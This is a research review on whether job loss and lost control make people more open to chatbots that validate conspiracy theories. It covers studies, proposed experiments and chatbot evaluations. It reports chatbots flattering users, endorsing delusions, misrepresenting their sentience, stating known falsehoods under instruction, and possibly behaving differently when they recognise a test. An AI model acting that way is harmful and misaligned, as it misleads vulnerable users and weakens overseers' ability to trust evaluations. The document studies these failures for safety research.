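*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* lists three conditions that, in theory, make people more likely to attribute human traits to a machine: not understanding how it works, needing to make sense of it to deal with it, and wanting company. Losing control might strengthen the second, and losing a job might strengthen the third. But the paper's experiments did not vary personal control. Participants identified threats with the help of a robot's advice, and the robot influenced them more if they considered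 it intelligent.

*The impact of AI anchor anthropomorphism on users' willingness to co-create value* examined perceived control in experiments on AI presenters in tourism livestreams. A more human-like presenter gave viewers a stronger feeling of real social contact, but less so among viewers with high perceived control. This implies that human-like machines have more effect on people who feel less in control. However, the outcome was willingness to take part in the broadcast, which is very different from believing a presenter's claims about a conspiracy.

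Some evidence also suggests that feeling a loss of control can go with less trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave people different information about the use of AI in bail decisions. Reading about the government's dependence on AI raised their average feeling of lost control from 4.2 to 5.4 and lowered their trust in the government from 3.3 to 2.7. Positive information about AI also raised the feeling of lost control slightly, to 4.6, but it increased trust. Lost control and trust therefore do not always move in opposite directions, and the source of the loss probably matters. If the warehouse had replaced its workers with machines, the worker might trust a chatbot less than before.

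The evidence is better for the second half of this route, from trust to belief. Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. In the Claude conversations, signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with emotional attachment to the chatbot and with treating it as an authority with better judgement than the user's own. But trust made people easier to persuade in either direction, so if losing control did increase trust in chatbots, it would make a misleading chatbot more dangerous and an accurate one more helpful.

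### Longer use

A person without a job has more free time and may have fewer people to talk to, so they may talk to a chatbot more often. This would give a sycophantic chatbot more chances to support a theory, even if each reply affected them no more than it would anyone else.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm. Among the 64 that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, but there was no comparison group to show whether this is longer than usual. The researchers judged that a delusion was clearly present in 102 cases, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the belief.

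Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may make a belief stronger and more preoccupying by repeatedly reinforcing it, until a harmless odd idea becomes a clinical delusion. They connect this with the stress-vulnerability model, in which stress causes illness mainly in people who are already vulnerable. They cannot test this amplification hypothesis with their data, because all 19 participants had shown delusional thinking.

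Other evidence gives less reason for concern. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen chatbots make mistakes. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants did not grow more certain as they had more sycophantic conversations. But neither study examined people who discuss the same suspicion with a chatbot every night, which is different from using one often for many tasks.

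*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared vulnerable and less vulnerable people over 21 days. The vulnerable group had more mental health conditions, more loneliness and lower self-esteem. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought using the chatbot had affected their social lives. But with only 31 vulnerable and 47 other participants, the comparison would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.65 standard deviations. It also measured social effects rather than beliefs.

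Showing that lost control and chatbot validation amplify each other would still require evidence that losing control makes people use chatbots more. Heavy reliance on Claude was associated with more potential for harm, but many heavily reliant users had lost other sources of support, and the conversations don't show whether the loss or the reliance came first.

### Distress that changes the replies

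The best evidence for the fourth route is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's experiment on sad messages. It makes this route plausible for a worker who tells a warm chatbot she is miserable, but nobody has tested the route for a worker who calmly says that nothing she does makes any difference.

### How the scale can create amplification

Even a perfect experiment could appear to find amplification when nobody is unusually susceptible. Suppose each supportive message multiplies a reader's odds that a plot exists by 1.5, as in the model by Chandra and colleagues. Four messages then multiply every reader's odds by about 5. The table shows the effect on people with different starting beliefs.

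| Belief before | Belief after four messages | Rise in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 36% | 26 |
| 30% | 68% | 38 |
| 60% | 88% | 28 |
| 80% | 95% | 15 |

If a chatbot's agreement multiplies everyone's odds of believing a conspiracy theory by five, its effect in percentage points depends on where belief starts. When belief starts at 10% among people with ordinary control and 30% among people with low control, agreement raises it by 12 more points in the low-control group, which looks like amplification. When belief starts at 30% and 60% instead, agreement raises it by 10 fewer points in the low-control group. In both cases everyone responded to the evidence in the same way, and there is no interaction on the odds scale.

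The right scale depends on the question. To test whether losing control changes how people weigh evidence, researchers should compare the change in odds. The change in percentage points is more useful for predicting harm. If people confront a city official once they are 60% sure of a conspiracy theory, the four messages move someone who started at 30% above that threshold but leave someone who started at 10% below it. Researchers should choose their main scale before they collect data and report results on both.

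Some results would not depend on this choice. If the chatbot's agreement raised belief in the low-control group and had no effect on the others, the effect would differ between groups in both points and odds. Comparing people who start with the same level of belief also removes most of the problem.

### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment to settle whether lost control and chatbot validation amplify each other would need four groups. Half of the participants would have a low sense of control and half an ordinary one. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that validates a conspiracy theory or one that discusses it neutrally.

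The design can also separate the four routes:

- **Starting belief:** Admit only people who are undecided about the theory, as Costello and colleagues did, and match the two halves on their first rating. The ratings of everyone screened would show whether people with low control start higher.
- **Trust:** Measure trust in the chatbot before the conversation, and check whether it accounts for any interaction.
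- **Length of use:** Give everyone the same number of messages.
- **Replies:** Write the replies without showing the chatbot anything about the person's mood or circumstances.

The last two would be easiest with a single message tailored only to the person's reasons for suspicion. In *Just the Facts*, one such message had about 79% of the effect of a full debunking conversation. It is unknown whether a single message works as well for bunking.

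An interaction requires many more people than a simple comparison of two chatbots, because it depends on four averages, each with its own error. The number needed in each group is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / I²

where SD is the standard deviation of the belief scores and I is the interaction to detect, both in points. The 1.96 sets the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a standard deviation of 20 points:

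| Interaction to detect | People per group | People in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| 3 points | about 1,400 | about 5,600 |

A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. The power calculation in *Just the Facts* implies about 22, and the margin of error for bunking in Costello and colleagues' study 1 implies about 17. With a standard deviation of 17, the numbers per group would fall to about 360 and 1,000.

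It is safer to plan for an interaction of 3 points than one of 5. Trust in AI, the strongest personal predictor so far, seems to add only 2 or 3 points per standard deviation to the effect of bunking. Personal control would have to matter about twice as much to produce a 5-point interaction between groups one standard deviation apart. Detecting a 3-point interaction would take more participants than the 3,996 in the four studies by Costello and colleagues combined.

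A large sample would also make a null result informative. With 500 people per group, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 3.5 points either way, so a result near zero would rule out strong amplification but not weak amplification. With 1,400 per group, the margin would be about 2 points.

### Why recruit people who have recently lost their jobs

Researchers could try to lower control with a writing task, but earlier tasks either failed to do so or also worsened people's mood. Such a task would also require a larger sample. Suppose the effect of a chatbot's agreement grows by 5 points for each standard deviation that control falls. The task in study 1 by Stojanov and colleagues lowered control by about 0.6 standard deviations, so it would produce an interaction of only 3 points, and the experiment would need 5,600 people. Two groups whose control differs by a full standard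 deviation would produce a 5-point interaction, which would require only 2,000 people.

People who have recently lost their jobs may differ that much from similar people in secure work, although researchers would have to check. They are also the people the question is about. But they may be poorer, angrier and more distrustful than the comparison group, and any of these differences could cause the interaction. The researchers should therefore measure income, distrust, anxiety and political powerlessness as well as personal control, and test which best predicts who responds to the chatbot's agreement.

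Researchers could also try to raise people's sense of control by randomly assigning half of the unemployed participants to receive, for example, job coaching a few weeks before talking to the chatbot. The rest could receive it afterwards. If coaching increased participants' sense of control and made them less responsive to a validating chatbot, that would be better evidence than any comparison between unemployed and employed people. However, coaching may also reduce anxiety, which could contribute to the result.

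There are ethical limits on what the validating chatbot can do. Costello and colleagues warned participants beforehand that information in the study might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims afterwards. An experiment with unemployed people would need at least these protections. It should also exclude anyone in acute distress or with a history of psychosis, and avoid theories about people's own employers, because a participant might act on them.

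A correction may not undo all of the chatbot's effects. Costello and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that a chatbot arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others it had not discussed. Participants rated only the original theory again after the correction, so it is unclear whether this wider effect went away. No one has shown that corrections work as well on people whose lives have just been upended. Researchers should start with a small group and follow up with them some weeks later before recruiting thousands.

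A safer version would reduce people's exposure to agreement instead of adding to it, so nobody would have to mislead people who had just lost their jobs. Researchers could recruit unemployed and employed people who already discuss a suspicion with an ordinary chatbot, and randomly give half of them a less sycophantic one. If agreement affects people with low control more, reducing it should help them more. The effect would probably be smaller than that of a chatbot instructed to persuade, so this version would need even more participants.

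## How to test chatbots for this risk

Researchers have built several tests of how chatbots reply to vulnerable users, but most concern delusions or mental health crises. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to vary economic threat while keeping the conspiracy claim the same.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, come from the collection described earlier. The tested model reads an excerpt up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes the next reply. The researchers score this reply and discard it. The model then reads up to the user's next message, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own, and writes another.

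Every model answers the same messages from real users, but the users can't react to the new replies. If a model says it isn't conscious, the user's next message will still respond to the original chatbot, which may have said that it was.

The test looks for 16 behaviours, using up to 50 excerpts for each:

| Category | Behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Affirming the user, restating what the user said, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, dismissing counterevidence, saying that others admire the user |
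| Delusion | Endorsing a delusion, misrepresenting its own sentience, misrepresenting its abilities, metaphysical themes |
| Relationship | Romantic interest, friendship, claiming a unique connection |
| Facilitating harm | Self-harm, violence |
| Discouraging harm | Self-harm, violence |

Another language model, GPT-5.1, rates how clearly each reply shows the behaviour. The article reports a kappa of 0.57 for agreement between GPT-5.1 and human raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the appendix gives 0.51 for GPT-5.1 on these 16 behaviours. Its labels matched those of the human majority about 80% of the time.

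In the original conversations, 86.2% of the scored replies showed the behaviours in the delusion category. When GPT-5.4 answered the same messages, 15.6% of its replies did. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the messages again, its rate was 50.3%, so about half of the drop occurred without a newer model. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay left out. If so, the test understates how badly they behave in ordinary use.

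The categories also combine behaviours that matter differently for conspiracy beliefs. The table shows three of them separately, as a percentage of replies.

| Replies by | Endorsed a delusion | Dismissed counterevidence | Affirmed the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 22.4 | 97.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 5.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.4 | 82.8 |
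| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 61.7 |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Its 15.6% figure came mostly from metaphysical talk and from misrepresenting its own sentience. It still affirmed users in most replies, which isn't necessarily a fault. The judge counted a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety as affirmation, and therefore as sycophancy, so a chatbot could improve its sycophancy score on this test just by being less warm.

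Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 behave worse. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before an excerpt, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Sycophancy did not clearly change. Tests that use only short conversations, including the main version of DelusionEval, may therefore miss part of the risk. The researchers kept the excerpts short because they had to remove identifying details by hand.

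### Simulating the user

Testers can simulate a user who reacts to what the chatbot writes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind called SIM-VAIL. The test combined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users in conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk.

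Replies were most concerning when the simulated user was prone to psychosis or mania, and they tended to get worse as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. The researchers had told the simulated users to look for ways to make the chatbot fail, so the scores measure how chatbots respond to that pressure, not how often ordinary users would get a concerning reply.

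SIM-VAIL also included psychologically healthy users who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots' replies to them were less concerning. This nearly tests whether a chatbot treats vulnerable people differently. However, the simulated users wrote their own messages, so a user prone to psychosis probably expressed stranger beliefs than a healthy one. The chatbots may have been responding to those beliefs rather than to how vulnerable the users seemed.

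In another part of the study, the researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and had the chatbot answer again, once after the user's original message and once after a calmer version. The calmer message led to a much safer reply. In a separate experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also less concerning, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. Since the two versions of each conversation were identical up to the change, the change must have caused the difference. A test of economic threat could use the same method.

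Two earlier tests, Psychosis-Bench and Spiral-Bench, also use simulated conversations about delusions. According to Moore and colleagues, many models confirmed delusions in Psychosis-Bench, and all the models tested in Spiral-Bench reinforced them. They note that neither test included a check of how reliably its scoring rules could be applied. *Lost in Delusion*, discussed earlier, varied distress as well as delusion, but the distress did not come from a specific event such as losing a job.

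### Asking about conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven chatbots responded to questions about nine conspiracy theories. In late 2024, the researchers asked scripted questions in the voice of someone "casually curious". Five of the theories were old, such as those about chemtrails and the assassination of President Kennedy. The other four concerned recent news, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The researchers coded the answers for ten features, including empathy, factual correction and *bothsidesing*, which means presenting a conspiracy theory as equal to well-sourced information.

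Most chatbots usually described the theory and countered it with facts. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" did worst, often treating both sides as equal and sending users to conspiracy websites. Leading questions, such as why the CIA killed Kennedy, did not produce worse answers than neutral ones. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% to neutral ones. But the leading and neutral questions differed in content, and the researchers did not press further when a chatbot disagreed.

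The results varied so much by topic that FitzGerald and colleagues suspect companies built safeguards for particular theories. For example, chatbots firmly rejected claims about 9/11 and Barack Obama's birthplace but were often non-committal about Kennedy. If the researchers are right, a good result on famous theories is weak evidence of how a chatbot will handle a suspicion that no company has anticipated, such as the warehouse worker's. The chatbots in the study are also about two years old, and its curious user never mentions any trouble of her own.

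### What recent system cards report

Developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists two mental health evaluations, one on suicide and self-harm and one on disordered eating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5.

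These evaluations cover important risks, but a model could do well on them and still tell the warehouse worker that she has uncovered a plot. The card for Mythos 5.1 also describes a broad audit of the model's behaviour, which covers misleading users, so Anthropic may check for delusions or flattery outside its short list of mental health tests.

The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it considers the falsehood fairly harmless. Those instructions come from the *system prompt*, the text a company uses to set up a chatbot, rather than from a frightened user. A better test could show whether a user's hardship puts similar pressure on the model.

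### A test that changes only the threat

A tester can write a message in which a user says that a developer has bought the lot next to a closed warehouse in her town, and asks whether she is right to think the owners and the city planned the closure years ago. The tester then sends the chatbot five versions. The first is the message alone. The next three each add one sentence, saying that she has just lost her job, is about to be evicted, or has learned that she is seriously ill. The fifth adds a harmless personal detail for comparison, such as having just repainted her kitchen, because any personal remark might make the chatbot friendlier.

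The hardship should not be evidence for the claim. If the user had worked at that warehouse, a chatbot might reasonably assume she knew something about the closure. The main test should therefore have her lose a job with an unrelated employer. Testers could add a more realistic version in which she worked at the warehouse, but they should analyse it separately.

The added sentence should also state the event without describing her feelings, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that sad messages widen the accuracy gap between warm and ordinary models. Other versions could add that she feels sad, or that nothing she does makes any difference. Comparing the versions would show whether the chatbot responds to the event, her sadness or her low sense of control.

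Two other features of the conversation should vary:

- **Truth:** Each message comes with a short file of invented records. In one version, emails show that the owners and officials agreed on the closure in advance. In the other, accounts show that orders had halved, and the developer first enquired about the land after the closure. The user's claim is the same in both. Without true conspiracies, a chatbot that rejected every suspicion would get a perfect score.
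- **History:** The message either opens the conversation or follows 200 earlier messages on everyday subjects, which are the same in every version. A further version could include earlier suspicions that the chatbot had endorsed, to separate the effect of length from the effect of past agreement.

Combining five disclosures, two files and two histories gives 20 versions of each claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in endorsements from 20% to 25% of replies, a tester needs about 1,100 replies per version, or 22,000 in all. The replies should come from many different claims, because repeated answers to the same claim tend to be similar. The cost is manageable. A single DelusionEval run of about 6,000 replies cost between $34 and $228 per model, including the judge, though long histories would cost more.

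### Four scores and an example

Each reply should get four separate scores from 0 to 10:

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Belief validation | How far the reply tells the user that her claim is right |
| Emotional validation | How well it acknowledges her feelings and situation |
| Accuracy | Whether it describes the records correctly and mentions those that matter |
| Practical help | Whether it offers a useful next step, such as requesting council minutes or applying for unemployment benefit |

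A chatbot should score high on belief validation only when the claim is true. It should score high on the other three measures regardless, although a user who mentions no trouble needs less comfort.

The numbers in this example are invented. They are average scores for one chatbot when the message opens the conversation. The last three rows come from replies to the false claim.

| Score | No hardship | Job loss | Change |
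| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief validation, false claim | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Belief validation, true claim | 8.0 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| Emotional validation | 3.0 | 7.5 | +4.5 |
| Accuracy | 8.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Practical help | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |

The chatbot comforts the user who has lost her job and gives her more practical help, as it should, but it also endorses her false claim more. The gap between its endorsement of true and false claims shrinks from 6.0 points to 5.0, so it is worse at telling her which suspicions are justified.

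An overall score would hide this problem. If a tester reversed the belief score for the false claim, so that higher is better, and averaged it with the other three scores, the result would be 5.9 without hardship and 6.9 with the job loss. The chatbot would appear to treat the unemployed user better, although it misleads her more.

The long histories show whether the problem grows over time. If belief validation for the false claim rose from 2.5 without hardship to 5.5 with the job loss, the effect of the job loss would be 3.0 points, twice as large as in a new conversation. Hardship and conversation length would then interact in their effect on the chatbot's replies. The experiment with human participants proposed in the previous section would test whether those replies change anyone's beliefs.

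### Errors by the judge

If a judge makes random mistakes, the test needs more replies, but the mistakes don't favour either result. Mistakes that depend on the user's hardship are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. A judge that confuses sympathy with endorsement would make such mistakes, since a chatbot will usually express more sympathy to someone who has lost her job.

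Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot never endorses the false claim, but the judge wrongly marks 10% of sympathetic replies and 2% of other replies as endorsements. If 80% of replies to the user who lost her job are sympathetic, and 20% of replies to the user without hardship are, the judge will mark endorsements in 8.4% of replies to the first user and 3.6% of replies to the second. This 4.8-point difference is almost as large as the effect the test is designed to detect.

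Testers can reduce this problem by hiding the hardship from the judge and removing purely sympathetic sentences from the replies before the judge scores them for belief validation. People should also check a random sample of replies from each version to see whether the judge makes more mistakes on some versions than on others.

Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. In SIM-VAIL, clinicians' ratings correlated with one another at 0.41, slightly less than the automated judge's ratings correlated with those of individual clinicians (0.49). Chi and colleagues found that untrained raters missed many endorsements. Weilnhammer and colleagues first used Claude models to play the users and judge the replies. When they used GPT-5 instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9. It was still the lowest score, but small differences between chatbots may depend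 on which models run the test.

### Artificial users and chatbots that recognise a test

Clinicians found the conversations in SIM-VAIL realistic and rated only 1% of exchanges clearly artificial. But the simulated users may not be typical. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't capture how education, language and culture affect the way people express distress. The fixed messages in the proposed test avoid some of the unpredictability of simulated users, but someone still has to write them. They should imitate real messages as closely as privacy allows, including vague and badly spelled ones.

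Testers should also run their tests on the product that people use. DelusionEval and SIM-VAIL both tested models through programmers' interfaces, without the instructions and memory that a consumer product may add. These additions can greatly change how a model responds. Anthropic found that the safety instructions used on its website made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit's conversations, these readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed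 the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Comparing matched messages helps only if the model is equally likely to treat each one as a test. A message that mentions an eviction and then a conspiracy theory may look more like a safety test than one that only asks about a warehouse. The model might then respond most carefully to messages that mention hardship, and the test would miss a problem that real users encounter.

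Testers could look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and compare how often these signs appear in each version. But this check may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Developers can also study their records of real conversations. With automated tools like those Sharma and colleagues used on Claude conversations, they could find users who raised a conspiracy theory and compare the chatbot's replies to those who had mentioned a recent hardship with its replies to those who had not. This could not replace the matched test, because the two groups would differ in other ways. But if the matched test found no effect of hardship and the real conversations showed a large one,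 developers would have reason to suspect that the model had detected the test.

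## How a chatbot should answer a threatened user

A good reply to the warehouse worker would give her a more accurate view of the closure and help her cope with losing her job. Researchers know a fair amount about how chatbots can correct conspiracy beliefs, but they tested this on ordinary survey participants, not on people who had recently lost a job or faced some other threat.

### What makes people believe less

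This research began in 2024 with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the theory with some participants, responding to the reasons they had given, and discussed an unrelated topic with the others, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

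In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale in the debunking group than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first experiment had not shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Those conversations could have worked for many reasons. The chatbot seemed neutral, stayed friendly, wrote at length and had a relevant fact for almost everything. *Just the Facts* tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants began about 81% sure of their theories on average.

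| Experiment | What participants received | Fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Advance notice that the chatbot would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| 1 | Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
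| 2 | Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Belief fell by 1.4 points even after an unrelated chat in the second experiment, so these techniques may have lowered it by only two or three points.

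Rapport doesn't explain why some of the chatbots worked better than others. The chatbot without facts had little effect, even though it built as much rapport as the standard one. The chatbot told to inform worked about as well as the standard one despite building far less rapport.

These comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so warmth or length might still matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, precision and reasoning, so the experiment does not show which of the three people need.

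### Whether facts can reach a belief that meets a need

Many psychologists have assumed that evidence has little effect on conspiracy beliefs because the beliefs meet needs, including the desire for control. On this view, if believing in a plot makes a layoff feel less random, a laid-off worker will keep believing in it whatever the company's accounts show.

The experiments are evidence against a strong version of this view. In *Just the Facts*, people who rated their theory as very or extremely important to their understanding of the world still lowered their belief by an average of 8 points when the chatbot used facts.

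In the 2024 experiments, belief in widespread conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed also fell by about 3 points, and most of that fall remained two months later. If a conspiracy theory supplies order that someone needs, losing it should make other conspiracy theories more attractive, because people replace one source of order with another, according to compensatory control theory. The participants could have turned to religion or the government instead, but the article does not report whether they did.

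A weaker version of the view could still be true. A need for control might make people more willing to adopt a conspiracy theory without making them unable to give it up. This need might also matter only for people who feel it acutely, and an experiment with ordinary volunteers would include few of them.

Facts did not persuade most believers that their theory was probably false. In *Just the Facts*, 17% of those who started above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the standard dialogue in the first experiment, and 23% did in the second. The others who changed their minds became less sure of the theory but did not come to think it was probably false. In the 2024 research, debunking also worked less well on people who distrusted institutions, so it could work less well on the warehouse worker if the layoff has destroyed her trust in the company and the city.

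### Asking questions or presenting both sides

A chatbot can also try to weaken a belief without arguing against it. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that asked people why they believed a theory and what doubts they had, but offered no facts. Other participants wrote down their reasons or their doubts. Belief fell in every group, and the chatbot did not do significantly better than the writing tasks. The study had no group that skipped reflection, so some of the fall may have happened anyway.

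Questioning also seems to weaken beliefs whether or not they are true. People who reflected on their doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, lost about as much confidence as people who did the same with a conspiracy theory. A chatbot that only asked questions might therefore talk the worker out of a justified suspicion as easily as an unjustified one.

The questions had no significant effect on the most conspiracy-minded third of participants. But in the first 2024 experiment, counterevidence lowered belief by about 9 points even among the tenth of participants who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories generally. Questions are probably more useful as a first step, because a chatbot can't answer the worker's reasons until it knows them.

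In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that offered eight articles on climate change. Four gave the mainstream view and four an "alternative" one, and two of the alternative articles alleged a secret plot. Participants chose at least four to read in summary.

Conspiracy believers trusted this chatbot more than other people did (5.5 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had first expected the opposite. Believers were also more eager to use such a chatbot again. A second study, with only 58 people, found the same pattern.

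Believers may have liked the chatbot because it gave their side half the space, which wrongly suggests that the two sides have equal support. In the first study, they also spent less time than other participants on three of the four mainstream articles. Dubey and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their beliefs about the climate.

The chatbot could use part of this approach with the warehouse worker. It could present the planned closure and the fall in orders as two possible explanations, which would show that it was taking her suspicion seriously. It should then say how well the evidence supports each one.

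### Five parts of a good reply

These findings and the earlier evidence on sycophancy suggest five things a chatbot should do. Only one has strong evidence that it lowers false belief.

| Part of the reply | Evidence that it lowers false belief |
| --- | --- |
| Give specific evidence | Strong for well-known theories |
| Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the claim | No clear effect either way |
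| Say which parts of the claim are true | Not tested separately |
| Help with what the user can control | Not tested in these experiments |
| Point to other people | Not tested in these experiments |

Specific evidence works best when it answers the reason a person gives. For example, if someone thinks the Moon landings were fake because the flag stood out without wind, a chatbot can explain that the flag had a rod along its top edge. A chatbot has plenty of information about Apollo but may have none about a local warehouse.

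A chatbot that lacks facts about the case can still explain what evidence would settle the question. In *Just the Facts*, chatbots sometimes argued that a real plot should leave traces such as an audit or a court filing, or that a motive is not evidence. *Just the Facts* did not test whether this reasoning works without facts about the case.

Acknowledging feelings is worthwhile because a frightened person deserves kindness, but it probably won't change what she believes. In the first experiment, the chatbot's use of rapport, which included attending to the feelings behind a belief, had almost no relation to how far belief fell, and there was no sign that it made the chatbot less persuasive. But sympathy risks turning into agreement, as it did in the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to be warm.

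The chatbot should say which parts of the user's suspicion are true, mainly for the sake of accuracy. A developer did buy the lot next door, and companies do plan layoffs in private. If the chatbot leaves these facts out, the worker has good reason to think it is biased. Participants who were not persuaded in *Just the Facts* often complained that the chatbot lacked objectivity, depth and evidence. But the chatbot should also mention the facts that point the other way, since a one-sided list of true facts can mislead.

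Helping the worker with benefits, an appeal against her dismissal or a job search might restore some of her sense of control. If low control contributes to her suspicion, this help could weaken the suspicion without the chatbot having to argue against it. None of these debunking experiments tested this approach, and the weak average link between personal control and conspiracy belief gives little reason to expect a large effect. Her need for an income is a better reason to help. A variant of the job-coaching experiment proposed earlier could test whether practical help also lowers belief.

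Other people can give the worker information and company that a chatbot can't. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to guide users towards friends, family or a mental health professional when appropriate. A union representative, an employment adviser or a local reporter may be more useful for a suspicion about a closure, because they may know what happened. Former colleagues can support her too, though they may share her theory.

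People may also be able to correct each other as well as chatbots can. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which debunking worked about equally well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. But most people would struggle to have the right facts ready.

### A sample reply

Suppose the worker writes that the warehouse has closed, that she has lost her job, and that a developer has bought the lot next door. She asks whether the owners and the city planned it all years ago. The chatbot could reply:

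"I'm sorry. Losing your job is frightening, and it makes sense that you want to know who decided it and when. The sale next door is real, and companies do sometimes plan closures in secret. But a developer might also buy land after hearing that a site is about to close, so we can't tell from the sale which came first. I don't know what happened. The council's minutes should show when the developer first approached the city, and the company's accounts may show whether orders were falling. If the talks began well before orders fell, that would support your suspicion. If you have a union representative, they may already have some of this information. Before that, have you applied for unemployment benefit? A late claim could cost you money, and I can help you with the form now."

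The reply neither confirms nor denies that she has spotted a pattern, because the chatbot lacks the information to judge. If the chatbot had reliable records showing that orders had halved before the developer appeared, the reply should state this plainly.

She might answer that the minutes will be useless because the city will have removed anything incriminating. Meyer and colleagues note that believers can count missing evidence in a theory's favour, as a sign of a cover-up. The chatbot could say that the minutes could be missing because of a cover-up or because there was no meeting, so their absence alone can't show which is true. It could then suggest a source that the city doesn't control, such as the developer's public filings.

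### What developers report

Anthropic says that Claude should respond with empathy to people seeking emotional support and be honest about its limits as an AI. The sample reply is consistent with both aims. However, a company that tries to make its chatbot less sycophantic can overcorrect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

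Reporting both measures reveals this trade-off. Newer models do not always improve on older ones. Anthropic reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety evaluations, which include user wellbeing.

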